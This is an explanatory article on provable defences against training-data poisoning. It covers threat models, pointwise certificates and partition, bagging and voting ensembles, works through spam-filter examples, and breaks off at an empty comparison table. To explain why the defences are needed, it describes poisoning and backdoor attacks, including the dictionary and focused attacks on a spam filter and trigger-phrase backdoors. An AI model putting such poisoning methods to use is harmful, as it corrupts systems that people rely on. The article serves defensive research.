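# Certified robustness against training-data poisoning: the guarantees and their assumptions

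## What does a certificate against poisoning promise?

Developers train a classifier by giving a learning algorithm a set of examples, each an input with a label. The algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs roughly match those labels, and the model then assigns labels to new inputs. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds, deletes or alters some of the training examples to change what the model later predicts. Attackers can often do this easily. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes developers who harvest data from anonymous sources on the web, where an attacker need only publish corrupted material and wait for a collecting program to find it. Other systems, such as spam filters, take examples directly from the public.

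A certificate against poisoning is a mathematical proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a given prediction or, in another version, raise the average error above a given bound.

### Poisoning a spam filter

Organisations retrain spam filters on the mail their users receive, so anyone who can send an email can contribute a training example. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this to attack SpamBayes, a widely used filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word by dividing the share of spam messages that contain it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. To classify a new email, it combines the scores of the words in the email that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail.

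For example, a spam filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages gives a raw score of 0 to a word that occurs in 1% of the legitimate messages and in no spam. If an attacker sends 100 spam messages that all contain the word, and the filter retrains on them, the word then occurs in about 2% of spam and its score rises to about 0.66.

Nelson and colleagues' "dictionary attack" does this with spam that contains an entire English dictionary. It aims to make the filter so bad overall that the victim switches it off. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless to most users. Their "focused attack" tries to block a particular email. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer might send the customer spam full of the rival's company and product names. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000,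 an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For a spam filter, the attacker might add a rare phrase to training messages labelled legitimate, so that the filter later lets through any spam containing that phrase. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also divides poisoning attacks into availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. It observes that ordinary accuracy monitoring usually exposes the general damage caused by availability poisoning. A targeted attack, such as the one that blocks a bid, is much harder to notice because the filter can still handle all other mail as before.

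Researchers turned to proofs because defences that had passed their tests kept failing later. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), most countermeasures address a specific attack and protect only against known methods. Chen, Li and colleagues write in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) that newer attacks have broken most of the heuristic defences, and attackers who plan for filters that discard outliers have defeated those too. NIST reports a similar pattern for attacks on inputs at test time, where one team circumvented 13 published defences. A test shows only whether a defence stops the attacks someone thought to try, while a proof about every possible attack of a given size also covers those nobody has thought of yet.

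### The definition

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced the pointwise certificate, which concerns the prediction on one particular input. Their key step was to treat training and prediction as a single function. Write f(D, x) for the label that input x receives from a model trained on the dataset D. Poisoning alters D and leaves x alone. A pointwise certificate of radius r at x is then the statement

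f(U, x) = f(D, x) for every dataset U within distance r of D.

Here D is the observed set, the data the trainer has. The clean set is the data as it would have been without the attacker, and the trainer may never see it. The certified radius is the largest r for which the certificate holds.

The definition requires f to give exactly one output for each dataset and input. Ordinary neural-network training doesn't guarantee this, because the result also depends on random starting values and the order of the examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, therefore sort the training examples and fix the random seed before training. Chen and colleagues point out that without such precautions, two runs on the same data could give different outputs for x even with no attacker.

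A certificate covers every dataset within the attacker's reach, so it holds regardless of what the attacker knows. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) allows an adversary who knows the data, the architecture, the seed and the parameters at each training step. This adversary can choose the worst dataset within reach, but the proof already covers it.

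### What the attacker may change

The main assumption is in how "distance" is defined. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and how to count the changes, and the poisoning budget is the largest amount of change the attacker is assumed to make.

Under label flipping, the attacker can change labels but not inputs. The distance between two training sets is the number of examples whose labels differ. This fits spam filtering when users mark messages as spam or not spam and some of them lie.

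A bound on changes to inputs needs two numbers. In Sosnin and colleagues' version, the attacker may modify at most n examples and may change each coordinate of an input, such as a pixel's brightness, by at most ε. If the labels stay fixed, the attack is called "clean-label", because the poisoned examples still look correctly labelled to a person checking them.

The most general of the common models lets the attacker insert and delete whole examples. Levine and Feizi measure distance in this model by the symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in only one of the two datasets. Altering an example counts as two changes because it means deleting the old version and inserting a new one. A radius of 9 therefore covers nine inserted emails, nine deleted emails, or four emails altered in any way.

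These conversions work in only one direction. A certificate for 2n insertions and deletions also covers n label flips, but a certificate for a thousand label flips gives no protection against one inserted example. Counting examples also doesn't limit how much each one contains. In Nelson and colleagues' experiment, 204 dictionary emails made up 2% of the training messages but contained about seven times as many words as the entire original dataset. A certificate for 204 insertions under the symmetric difference covers that attack too.

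### A worked example with seven emails

Suppose a crude spam filter classifies a new email by one word in it, "invoice". It takes the majority label among the training emails that contain the word, with ties going to spam. The observed training set has seven such emails, five labelled legitimate and two labelled spam, so the filter lets the new email through.

The legitimate side leads by five votes to two. An insertion or a deletion can reduce this lead by at most one, so the legitimate side still leads after any two changes. Three changes can produce a tie, so the certified radius is 2. A label flip can move one vote to the other side, which reduces the lead by two. One flip can make the vote four to three and a second can reverse the result, so the certified radius for label flips is 1.

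Now suppose the attack has already happened, and the attacker inserted two of the five emails labeled legitimate. The clean set then has three legitimate emails and two spam. It is at distance 2 from the observed set, which is within the radius, so the certificate guarantees that training on it gives the same verdict. If the attacker instead inserted four of the five, the clean set has one legitimate email and two spam, and a filter trained on it would have blocked the message. The attack succeeded, but the certificate is still true because it covers only datasets within distance 2, and the clean set is at distance 4.

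The seven emails look the same in both cases. A certificate therefore establishes only that if the clean set lies within the radius, training on it would have given the same prediction. Evidence that the clean set does lie within the radius has to come from outside the proof, for instance from knowing how many messages strangers could have put into the training set. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, accordingly define robustness over the datasets that an attacker could have turned into the observed one. If someone suspects that 10 training examples are malicious but does not know which, the proof has to cover every way of deleting 10 examples. Against an attacker who only inserts examples, the relevant datasets are therefore smaller than the observed set. Flips and symmetric difference avoid this complication because the distance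 is the same in both directions.

Poisoning can also shrink the certified radius without changing the prediction. Suppose all seven emails are genuine and an attacker adds two spam messages containing "invoice". The vote becomes five to four, so the email still gets through, but the radius drops from 2 to 0. In general, by the triangle inequality, an attack of size s on a clean set with true radius r leaves a true radius of at least r − s.

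### Unchanged is not the same as correct

Suppose the email in the example is a fake invoice, and the filter wrongly lets it through with a certified radius of 2. The certificate still holds, because it guarantees only that poisoning within that radius did not cause the verdict. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". Rosenfeld considers this the right kind of assurance for decisions such as loans and parole, where the worry is that someone tampered with the data to force an outcome.

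The formal definition in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) explicitly requires the guarantee to hold whether or not the predicted label is right. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of a learner that ignores its training data and always predicts "negative", which has an unlimited radius on every input.

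Certifying that a prediction is correct requires an assumption about the true labels. Balcan and colleagues assume that some rule in a known class labels all clean examples correctly. For an input x, their learner returns a label and a level η, and the label is correct if the assumption holds and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training set. Under these conditions, the true rule mislabels at most a fraction η of the training set, so it is among the rules in the class with training error at most η. If all of those rules agree on x, their shared label must be correct.

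Guaranteeing a correct prediction works well for narrow classes of rules. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that if two rules in the class fit the training set perfectly but disagree about a test input, the learner has to abstain on that input. A learner with a highly flexible class can therefore certify almost nothing. Blum and Saless propose a modified definition that allows nontrivial guarantees in such cases, but most work on certificates for neural networks guarantees only that the prediction is unchanged.

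### One prediction, a batch of predictions, or an average

Researchers also consider correctness when they measure how good a certified method is. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that budget. *Run-Off Election* (2023) calls this the "certified fraction". Suppose a filter classifies four of five test emails correctly, with radii 1, 2, 4 and 6, and gets the fifth wrong with radius 9. Certified accuracy is 80% at budget 0, 60% at budget 2 and 40% at budget 3. The fifth email never counts because it is misclassified. Median certified robustness is the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%. With five emails, certified accuracy can't be exactly 50%, so the median is the largest budget at which at least half the emails still count, which is 2.

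Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget on each test input, with a different poisoned dataset every time, as Levine and Feizi note. A real attacker gets one training set for all the inputs, so certified accuracy can overstate the damage an attack could do. Suppose the prediction for a second email depends on the word "meeting", again with five legitimate training emails against two spam, and no training email contains both this word and the first email's. Each prediction has a radius of one label flip, so at a budget of two flips neither has a pointwise certificate. Yet overturning both predictions takes four flips, so an attacker with two can overturn only one of them.

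A collective certificate bounds how many predictions in a batch one poisoned dataset can change at once. Chen and colleagues compute this bound for ensembles, in which many models trained on different samples of the data vote on each answer. They search for the choice of poisoned examples that changes the most predictions, then subtract that number from the batch size to get the number of predictions guaranteed to stay the same. The search is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in every case), so they also split the batch into small groups and add up the worst case for each. This is faster and gives a weaker but still valid bound. With groups of one, it gives the pointwise count.

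A distributional guarantee bounds the average error over a whole population of inputs. It normally holds with high probability and assumes that the clean training data and the test data come from the same distribution. It may be the more useful guarantee for someone who cares about a filter's overall quality. But it does little to protect the contractor's rival, because a filter with a guaranteed error of at most 1% can still block the one bid that matters. For this reason, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed pointwise certificates, which in their version need no assumption about where the data come from.

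### How close the proof comes to the truth

A radius can be found by retraining on every dataset the attacker could produce, but this quickly becomes infeasible. Drews and colleagues illustrate the problem with 13 points on a number line, coloured white or black, and a learner that picks one threshold to separate the colours. The learner splits the line at 10. Seven of the nine points on the lower side are white, so it classifies the number 5 as white. Checking that this prediction survives the removal of up to two points takes 92 rounds of training. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals, it would take about 10^23 rounds.

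Antidote reasons about all the datasets together. Removing any two points leaves the threshold of 10 as a best split and keeps the share of white points below it between 5/7 and 1, so white is always the majority there. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that one image would keep its label with up to 192 poisoned training examples. Checking this by retraining on every possible dataset would take about 10^432 rounds of training.

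Antidote tracks ranges of values, and a range can include combinations that no actual dataset produces. Its certificates are sound, meaning they never overstate the radius, but these extra combinations can make them understate it. A prediction that Antidote fails to certify may therefore still be robust. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) has the same limitation for models trained by gradient descent.

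An exact certificate gives the true radius, and Sosnin and colleagues call a method that produces one "sound and complete". Their method writes the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem and solves it fully, which they have managed only for small models. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that finding the exact radius against label flips is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and they compute lower and upper bounds instead. Exact certification can be easier for models with special structure. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives a polynomial-time exact method against label flips for idealised networks of infinite width.

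Some certificates also have a small chance of being false. Methods that add random noise to the training data need the average result over all possible noise, which they usually estimate from a finite sample. The certificate then holds with high probability, and more samples raise that probability but never to 100%. Deterministic certificates have no such failure rate. Levine and Feizi get theirs by avoiding random sampling, and Rosenfeld and colleagues by bounding the average with a formula. A deterministic certificate still may not hold for every training run. The exact certificates of Sosnin and colleagues apply to one starting point and one order of the data, so a developer who retrains with a different seed has to compute them again.

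## How does splitting the training data limit a poisoned example?

A filter that takes the majority label among seven emails is easy to certify because each email has one vote. In a neural network, however, every training example adjusts the same parameters, so one inserted example could in principle affect every prediction, and it is hard to prove a useful limit on how much. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem with Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which trains many networks on separate pieces of the data and has them vote. An inserted example may completely corrupt one network, but it doesn't affect the others.

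### Splitting, training and voting

The trainer first chooses the number of partitions, k. The trainer then applies a hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a whole number, to each training example and divides the result by k. The remainder is the number of the example's partition. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 100,523 goes into partition 23.

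The trainer then trains one base model on each partition, using only that partition's data. Each of the k base models predicts a label for a new input, and the label with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed list.

### The theorem and its proof

Let n_c be the number of base models that vote for label c on the input x, and suppose c wins on the observed set D. For each other label c′, let t_c′ be 1 if a tie between c and c′ would go to c′, and 0 if it would go to c. Levine and Feizi prove that the prediction stays c for every dataset U whose symmetric difference from D is at most

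r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all labels c′ other than c and the brackets mean rounding down.

An example's partition depends only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one partition. If D and U differ by r insertions and deletions, at most r partitions differ. The other partitions are unchanged, so they produce the same base models and the same votes. In the worst case, all r affected base models switch their votes from c to the same rival c′. Then c loses r votes and c′ gains r, which shrinks the lead by 2r. Label c still wins as long as n_c − r is at least n_c′ + r + t_c′, and solving for r gives the formula.

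For example, suppose 50 base models cast 30 votes for "legitimate", 12 for "spam" and 8 for "newsletter". "Legitimate" leads "spam" by 18 votes, so the radius is 9 if ties go to "legitimate". Nine changes could make the vote 21 to 21, and "legitimate" would still win. If ties go to "spam", the ninth change could reverse the result, so the radius is (30 − 13)/2 = 8.5, rounded down to 8.

To overturn the first version, an attacker needs at least ten changes in ten different partitions, each of which turns a base model from "legitimate" to "spam". A second change in the same partition doesn't help, because that partition's model has only one vote. Altering an email counts as two changes because the original email may leave one partition and the altered one may enter another.

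The trainer can calculate the radius from the votes on the observed training set, without seeing the clean set. This works because the theorem, as stated in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), applies to any two training sets.

### What the hash may depend on

The proof fails if adding one example can move others to different partitions. Suppose a trainer assigns emails to partitions in order of arrival, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2 and so on. An attacker who inserts one email at the front moves every later email to the next partition, and all 50 partitions change. Shuffling the emails with a fixed random seed has the same weakness, because an extra email changes the shuffle. Levine and Feizi therefore require the hash value to depend only on the example itself.

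Information can also leak between partitions during training. Levine and Feizi found that the code they had adapted rescaled images using constants computed from the whole training set, even when training on only a small part of that set. One inserted image could have shifted those constants for every base model, so they computed the constants separately for each partition.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the rule. If an attacker might poison an item, its partition must not depend on any other item the attacker might poison, but it may depend on data the trainer knows to be clean. The theorem doesn't require the examples to be statistically independent. Gosch and colleagues use this to certify networks that learn from linked items, such as research papers that cite each other. They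 assign each link to a partition by hashing the features of the two items it joins, which works because their threat model lets the attacker change links and labels but not features.

An attacker who knows the hash might try to target particular base models, for instance by brightening a few pixels until the sum gives the desired remainder. Wang and Feizi (2023) write in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the pixel sum has led some researchers to assume such targeting is easy. They replace it with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels, which is harder to manipulate. The certificate holds with either hash, because the proof assumes the attacker can put each change in whichever partition does the most damage.

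### Training has to be repeatable

The proof also requires an untouched partition to produce the same vote every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and use each partition's number as its random seed. A shared seed would also satisfy the theorem, but it makes the base models more likely to make the same mistakes. In one test with 3,000 base models, the ensemble was 91.60% accurate with a shared seed and 93.90% with different seeds, even though the individual models were slightly better with the shared one.

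Fixing the seed may not be enough, because identical seeds can still give different results on different hardware or after a software update, according to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the machine-learning library PyTorch. Some settings force repeatable results, but they often slow training. One cause of the differences is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes how effects this small can leave two runs of the same configuration with meaningfully different models. It also cites DeepSeek-V4, a large language model whose developers made their training software deterministic from end to end, so this is achievable even at that scale.

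The certificate is a claim about what training on the clean set would have produced. Nobody has to carry out that training run, but the claim is justified only for a run with the same software, hardware and settings as the actual one.

### When the attacker can change only labels

Under the theorem above, a radius of 9 covers only four label flips. DPA also wastes information when an attacker can only flip labels. The inputs are all intact, but with 50 partitions, each base model ignores about 98% of them.

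Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised variant, SS-DPA, deals with both problems. Semi-supervised learning uses a large set of inputs of which only a few have labels. The trainer sorts all the inputs without looking at their labels and assigns them to the k partitions in turn. This would be unsafe against insertions, but flipping a label doesn't change the order, so the example stays in its partition and each flip affects at most one vote. The formula for the radius is the same, except that r now counts label flips, and the 30–12–8 vote is safe against nine flips.

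Assigning inputs to partitions in turn also makes the partitions equal in size, whereas a hash makes them only roughly equal. Equal sizes help because a model usually loses more accuracy from having fewer examples than it gains from the same number of extra ones. On handwritten digits with 3,000 partitions, this raised the median certified robustness from 606 flips to 645.

Each base model may learn from every input, but only from the labels in its own partition. Training k models on the full set of inputs would take a lot of computation, so Levine and Feizi first train one network on the unlabelled images to extract useful features. They use RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated, and SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of the same image. The base models share these features, and each learns only how they relate to the labels.

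Because every base model relies on the same features, one altered or inserted image could influence all the votes, and the theorem would no longer apply. The unlabelled inputs must therefore be trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for a company that photographs its own products and pays outside workers to label the images, but not for a spam filter, whose inputs come from strangers. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that corrupting as little as 0.1% of the unlabelled data could make models misclassify chosen inputs, though those tests used other kinds of semi-supervised learning.

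### The original results

Levine and Feizi tested both methods on three standard image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. GTSRB has 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives some of their results. Clean accuracy is the whole ensemble's accuracy after training on the unpoisoned dataset.

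| Dataset | Changes counted | Partitions | Median certified robustness | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of one base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | insertions and deletions | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | insertions and deletions | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
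| CIFAR-10 | insertions and deletions | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| GTSRB | insertions and deletions | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | insertions and deletions | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |
| MNIST | label flips | 3,000 | 645 | 93.90% | 57.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | label flips | 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | label flips | 250 | 124 | 90.33% | 86.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | label flips | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |
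| GTSRB | label flips | 400 | 176 | 95.80% | 83.60% |

These were the first pointwise certificates against insertions and deletions for deep networks, and they are much stronger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The median certificate covers 509 changes on MNIST, about 0.85% of the training set, but only nine on CIFAR-10, less than 0.02%. Wang and colleagues report that DPA correctly certifies just over 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten changes and about 34% against 20.

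The results for label flips are much stronger on CIFAR-10 because the base models start with features learned from all 50,000 images. The median is 392 flips, compared with 175 for the earlier method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which adds random noise to the labels. On MNIST, the corresponding figures are 645 and fewer than 200.

An ensemble can be right 93% of the time when its members are right only half the time, because the wrong votes are split among several digits. With 3,000 partitions, each MNIST base model is trained on about 20 images, and on average about 1,486 of the 3,000 models vote for the correct digit. If the other 1,514 votes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each would get about 168, and the correct digit would win with a radius of 659. In practice, wrong votes concentrate on digits that look alike, and some images are harder than others, which would explain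 why the measured median radius is lower.

### Choosing the number of partitions

An ensemble of k base models cannot have a radius above k/2, because even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only k. A trainer who wants a certificate against 100 changes therefore needs at least 200 partitions. But more partitions leave less data for each base model, which makes the models weaker and their votes more divided.

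On CIFAR-10, when an attacker can insert and delete training examples, adding partitions hurts more by weakening the base models than it helps by adding votes. With 50 partitions, each base model trains on about 1,000 images, and the median radius of 9 corresponds to a lead of about 18 votes out of 50. With 250 partitions, each trains on about 200 images, and the median lead shrinks to about 10 votes out of 250. With 1,000 partitions, each trains on about 50 images, or five per class. The ensemble then classifies fewer than half the test images correctly even with no attack, so certified accuracy is below 50% at every attack budget and no median radius can be reported.

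With label flips, by contrast, the median at 50 partitions is already at its ceiling of 25, so only more partitions can raise it. Going from 50 to 1,000 partitions raises the median from 25 flips to 392 and lowers clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. Levine and Feizi use the maximum number of partitions on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, giving each base model a single label, and certify against thousands of flips.

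The size of the dataset is therefore the main limit on k, and some datasets are too small to split at all. Gosch and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven classes, in which 40% of the papers have labels available for training. Splitting those labels into 281 partitions leaves about four in each, so most base models are trained without any examples of some classes. Even with 80 partitions, accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with about 79% for one model trained on everything. Gosch and colleagues improve on this by generating extra labels and links separately within each partition, which keeps the partitions independent.

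Another solution is to use base models that learn more from each example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) reports experiments with data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, for example with different colours or angles. With better augmentation, base models on CIFAR-10 reached the same accuracy with half as much data. This allowed twice as many partitions, and at similar certified accuracy the number of changes the ensemble could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. Levine and Feizi had seen a smaller effect when they evened out the lighting in the traffic-sign photographs, which raised the median with 50 partitions from 20 changes to 23. Better base models can therefore improve on the figures in the table.

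Wang and Feizi suggest a rule of thumb for choosing k: divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples a single model needs to reach acceptable accuracy. If 1,000 photographs are enough, a dataset of 50,000 can support about 50 partitions. A trainer can check this with little compute by training one model on a small fraction of the data before building the ensemble. Voting usually makes the ensemble somewhat more accurate than its members, so the rule is slightly conservative.

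Wang and Feizi's own tests show how restrictive this can be. They used a version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model classified 52.53% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.92% with three partitions, which can never certify against more than one change, and to 18.29% with 16, which can never certify against more than eight. On an easier version of the task, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among 100 guesses, using 16 partitions reduced accuracy much less, from 97.03% to 83.17%.

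### The cost of training and prediction

Training thousands of networks can take less than a day, because each one trains on only a small part of the data. In Levine and Feizi's tests on a single graphics processor, each CIFAR-10 base model took about 1.5 minutes to train with 50 partitions and 0.3 minutes with 1,000, for totals of about 75 minutes and five hours. The 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours in total, mostly because each training run has a fixed overhead however little data it uses. The base models don't depend on each other, so a trainer with more processors can train them at the same time.

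Prediction requires extra computation for as long as the ensemble is in use, because all k base models have to process every new input. If each is the same size as the original model, an ensemble of 50 needs 50 times as much computation for each prediction. Wang and Feizi argue that a model trained on a fraction of the data can also be smaller. The computation in most networks grows with the square of the width of their layers, so they divide the width by the square root of k, which should keep the ensemble's total computation about the same as the original model's.

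On ImageNet, making the models narrower offset the added training time but only part of the added prediction time. Sixteen narrow models took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. But they took six to eight times as long as the full-sized model to classify the 50,000 test images, depending on how many images were processed at once. Some parts of a network, such as the final layer that scores the 1,000 classes, shrink only in proportion to the width, and these parts account for much of the computation in narrow models.

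The number of partitions needed, and so much of this drawback, depends on how pessimistic the certificate is. The theorem assumes that a single change to a base model's 1,000 training photographs can change its vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* finds that a white-box certificate, which checks how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote, can sometimes do better with far fewer partitions. *Run-Off Election* points out that a plurality vote also leaves out information from the base models that support neither of the two leading labels, such as the eight that chose "newsletter".

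## Can the same ensemble be certified against more poison?

DPA's certified radius depends only on the vote totals. In the vote of 30 for "legitimate", 12 for "spam" and 8 for "newsletter", with ties going to "legitimate", the radius was nine. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the totals alone, because a single change to the training data might flip any one base model's vote.

Besides the vote totals, the trainer usually knows which models voted for which label, how each model scored the labels it rejected, and how each model responds to its training data. Researchers have used this information to prove larger certified radii. Some methods work on models already trained with DPA, while others change how the ensemble divides its data or counts its votes.

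### Voting over random subsamples

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an older way to build an ensemble. It trains each base model on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so an example can appear in several samples or more than once in one sample. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging resists poisoning whatever learning algorithm the base models use.

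Suppose the training set has n examples and each subsample consists of m draws. Let p₁ be the probability that a model trained on a random subsample gives the input x the winning label, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. If an attacker alters r examples, each draw misses them with probability 1 − r/n, so the whole subsample misses them with probability (1 − r/n)^m. The share of subsamples that contain at least one altered example is therefore

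q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^m.

The other subsamples are unaffected, and their models vote as before. In the worst case, all the models in the affected share used to vote for the winner and now vote for the runner-up. The winner loses q and the runner-up gains q, so the prediction is safe as long as p₁ − p₂ > 2q. Solving for r gives

r < n(1 − (1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2)^(1/m)).

For example, with the 60,000 training images of MNIST, 100 draws per subsample and 100 altered images, about 15.4% of subsamples contain an altered image. The winning digit then needs a lead of about 31 percentage points.

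Insertions and deletions also change the size of the dataset. To cover them, Jia and colleagues require that for every possible new size n′ from n − r to n + r,

(n′/n)^m − 2((max(n, n′) − r)/n)^m + 1 < p₁ − p₂.

Setting n′ = n gives the condition for alterations again. An altered example counts as one change here but two in DPA, so a radius of 10 covers ten altered examples here and five in DPA.

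This bound is tight in a limited sense. Jia and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, for any larger r some learning algorithm has the same vote probabilities on the observed set, but its winning label loses or ties after r changes. They construct this algorithm to react to poison in the worst possible way. So vote probabilities alone can't support a larger certificate, but a real neural network may well withstand more poison.

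The exact probabilities can't feasibly be computed, because the MNIST example has 60,000^100 possible sequences of draws. Jia and colleagues instead train 1,000 models and use their votes to calculate a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂. If the two bounds overlap, the method abstains. Jia and colleagues set the confidence level so that the chance of even one false certificate among 10,000 test images is at most 0.1%. Wang and colleagues object that a deployed service keeps receiving new inputs, so the chance of a false certificate grows over time.

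With 100 draws per subsample, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 changes. On CIFAR-10, according to Wang and colleagues, it certified fewer than 40% of test images against ten changes and fewer than 25% against 20, compared with DPA's 46% and 34%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to bagging, since its ten changes can all be alterations.

### Reusing each example in several subsets

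DPA's bound assumes that every poisoned example reaches a model that voted for the winner. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation makes this worst case rarer by assigning each example to a fixed group of models, whose votes the trainer can check.

The trainer chooses k, as in DPA, and a second number d. A hash function splits the data into kd small partitions, and each partition goes into d of the kd training subsets. With k = 50 and d = 16, CIFAR-10 splits into 800 partitions of about 62 images. Each of the 800 base models trains on 16 partitions, or about 1,000 images, the same number as under DPA with 50 partitions. An inserted image can affect 16 of the 800 models, or one fiftieth of the votes, as in DPA.

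The gain comes from disagreement among those 16 models. Suppose the attacker wants "spam" to overtake "legitimate". Switching a model's vote from "legitimate" to "spam" reduces the lead by two, and switching one from "newsletter" to "spam" reduces it by one. If a model already voted "spam", poisoning it doesn't reduce the lead. The trainer adds up these reductions over the d models that use each small partition, which gives the most that poison in that partition can reduce the lead. The prediction is certified against r changes if the r largest totals add up to no more than the lead, or no more than one less than the lead if a tie would go to "spam". The same must hold for every other rival label. DPA in effect assumes that every change reduces the lead by the maximum, 2d.

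Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a cat. Six DPA models cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird", so switching one model from "cat" to "dog" produces a 2–2 tie. Finite Aggregation with d = 2 has 12 models, which cast six votes for "cat" and two for each of the others. Here, no small partition feeds two models that both vote "cat", so one poisoned example can remove at most one vote from "cat" while adding two to "dog", and "cat" still wins five votes to four.

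Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the new bound by applying it and DPA's formula to the same trained models. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the new bound increased the radius for 38% of test images, by an average of 1.18 changes. On MNIST with k = 1,200 and d = 32, it increased the radius for 58% of images, by an average of about 18 changes. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, but the trainer must train d times as many models.

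Finite Aggregation is also closely related to bagging. As d grows, the training subsets come to resemble independent random samples that include each example with probability 1/k. Wang and colleagues prove a certificate for this limit too. It uses how often the models trained on a particular example vote for each label, while the certificate of Jia and colleagues uses only the overall lead. Nobody can compute the limit exactly, but Finite Aggregation approximates it with a finite set of models and has no chance of a false certificate.

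### A second round between the top two labels

In the 30–12–8 vote, the eight models that chose "newsletter" don't affect whether "legitimate" beats "spam". *Run-Off Election* (ROE) lets them affect it by adding a second round between the two labels with the most votes. A neural network scores every label before it outputs the one with the highest score, so each model can vote in the second round for whichever of the two labels it scored higher.

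Suppose seven of the eight "newsletter" models score "legitimate" above "spam". The second round then ends 37 to 13, and "spam" needs 13 captured models instead of ten to win. But the attacker now has other ways to change the result, and the certificate has to cover all of them.

One way is to eliminate "legitimate" in the first round, which requires both other labels to overtake it. After 13 captures, "legitimate" still has 17 votes and the other two share 33, so they can't both reach 18. A 14th capture can make the vote 16–17–17, which eliminates "legitimate". Another way is for "newsletter" to beat "spam" in the first round and "legitimate" in the second. If ten of the 12 "spam" models score "legitimate" above "newsletter", "legitimate" starts the second round ahead by 40 to 10, and reversing that takes 16 captures. The smallest successful attack therefore needs 13 changes, and the certified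 radius rises from 9 to 12.

In general, the certificate takes the smallest successful attack over all choices of labels. When two labels must both overtake the winner, it isn't obvious how the attacker should divide the captured votes between them. For DPA, dynamic programming solves this by building up the answer from smaller vote gaps. The second round also works with Finite Aggregation, using a separate bound on how much each small partition can help both labels overtake the winner.

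The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is for insertions and deletions.

| Method | k | Base models trained | Certified accuracy at 10 changes | Certified accuracy at 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
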